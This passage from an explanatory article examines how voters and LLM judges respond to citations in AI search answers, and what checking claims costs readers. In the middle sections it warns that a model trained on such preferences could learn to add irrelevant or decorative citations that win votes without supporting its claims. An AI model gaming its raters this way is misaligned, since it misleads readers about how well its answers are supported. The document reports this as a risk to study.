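Readers also show what they value when they choose between two answers. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran a website where people asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed search-augmented models and voted for one. The site collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

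The researchers estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. A coefficient β can be turned into a probability:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)

An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival, but otherwise equal, had a 55% chance of winning (β = 0.209). An LLM judge then compared claims with their cited pages in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. A one-standard-deviation lead in either gave about a 57% chance of winning, so voters hardly distinguished between them.

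These are correlations. An answer with many citations may also be more thorough in ways the analysis didn't capture, and Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled experiments to find the cause.

Researchers judging answers in their own field were more critical of citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature, whose users clearly preferred citations that matched the text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the site's votes, cast by 102 researchers, allowing for the length and content of the answers. A lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar lead in the variety of its sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators also marked answers down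 when the citation numbers in the text didn't match the reference list.

The two sites had different users, questions and models, so expertise may not be the whole explanation. The contrast still matters because developers use votes like these to train models, and a model can learn to add irrelevant citations if voters reward them. Nakano and colleagues had a similar concern about WebGPT's graders.

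The risk remains when LLM judges replace the voters. Hou and colleagues tested four judges that couldn't open the sources. On the *SciArena* answers, all four favoured varied citations by 5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8 points for the researchers who voted. A model trained to score well with such a judge could make its reference list look better without supporting its claims any better.

### Whether citations help people catch errors

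Higher trust is good when an answer is right. None of these studies measured whether citations help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, which would be more useful to know.

An experiment could test whether citations help readers catch errors by planting errors in half of a set of answers and randomly choosing who sees citations. The researchers would then count the errors each group caught and the correct answers it rejected. They need both counts because people also catch more errors when a design makes them doubt everything.

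Li and Aral tested one design that might have this problem, colouring parts of an answer orange where the model had low confidence and, in some versions, green where it had high confidence. The colours lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and trust fell even when people saw both colours. People also spent about five seconds less on each question, so their doubts didn't lead them to look more closely. Li and Aral cite earlier studies in which similar colouring helped programmers find faulty AI-written code and alerted shoppers to possibly misleading product information. Colouring may therefore work better when people have a definite task. Showing another group Google's own explanation of how its overviews work had no effect on trust on average.

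Neither Li and Aral nor Ding and colleagues tested quoted passages, links to the exact passage or warnings on unsupported claims. There are good reasons to expect each of these to help, but each could also mislead:

| Design | Why it might help | How it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted passage beside the claim | The reader can compare the two in seconds | The quotation may leave out context that changes its meaning |
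| Link to the exact passage | The reader doesn't have to search a long page, and the context is still there | Support elsewhere on the page is easy to miss |
| Warning on an unsupported claim | The reader knows where to look first | The reader may assume that every claim without a warning is sound |

Warnings also depend on the checker behind them, and readers may learn to ignore one that raises many false alarms.

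### What checking costs

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with its own source, and it takes two minutes to open a source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. Checking everything takes 20 minutes. Checking three claims at random takes six, but how much this reveals depends on how many of the ten are unsupported:

| Unsupported claims in the answer | Chance that three random checks find at least one |
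|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 92% |

If a reader checks three of ten cited claims at random, and two of the ten are unsupported, the chance of missing both is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%. Three checks will usually expose an answer with many unsupported claims, but will probably miss a single one. To have a 90% chance of finding the only unsupported claim among ten, the reader would have to check nine.

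If each claim independently has an 11% chance of being unsupported, the rate that Xu and colleagues found, about 69 of every 100 ten-claim answers contain at least one unsupported claim. A reader who checks three random claims in each answer would find an unsupported one in about 30 of those 69 answers and miss the problem in the other 39.

Checking the claims that matter most to the reader is usually better than picking claims at random. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines are safe together should check that claim and can skip the one about when the first medicine went on sale. Random checks are more useful for judging a service over time. A person who checks three random claims a day for 30 days will have checked 90 claims, in a total of three hours. If ten of them fail, the estimated failure rate is 11%, give or take about 6.5 percentage points, for the kinds of questions that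 person asks.

Checking a citation is often not worth the reader's time. If that time is worth $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1. When 11% of cited claims are unsupported, checking one is worthwhile only if relying on an unsupported claim would cost more than about $9 on average ($1 ÷ 0.11). Most questions about films and football don't meet that threshold, but many about health, law or money do.

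### When almost nobody checks

One view is that citations are useful even if few readers open them, because other people can check them. Xu and colleagues could audit AI Overviews this way only because Google had cited sources. Journalists and competitors can do the same, and a company that expects outside audits has a reason to reduce its errors.

Checking by readers works best when many people read the same text. If one reader corrects a Wikipedia article, everyone who reads it later benefits. A chatbot usually writes its answer for one person, so if that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will. Even if an audit has measured how often the service fails, that person can't learn from it whether this particular answer is wrong.

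The opposing view is that unchecked citations make an answer seem more reliable than it is. Seo and colleagues assume that users treat citations as evidence and rarely verify them, and the click data support the second assumption. The inflation answer shows the danger, since its references raised trust in a mistake that their titles could have exposed.

The experiments support keeping citations more than removing them. Ding and colleagues' participants rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.73 out of 10, and citations added only about 0.4 points. Removing citations would therefore leave most of that trust in place while taking away the easiest way to check whether it is justified.

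Companies could reduce readers' unearned trust in citations by using software to check each claim against its source before showing the citation, then correcting or removing the claims that fail. The software would make some mistakes, but it would check every answer, including those whose readers never open a link.
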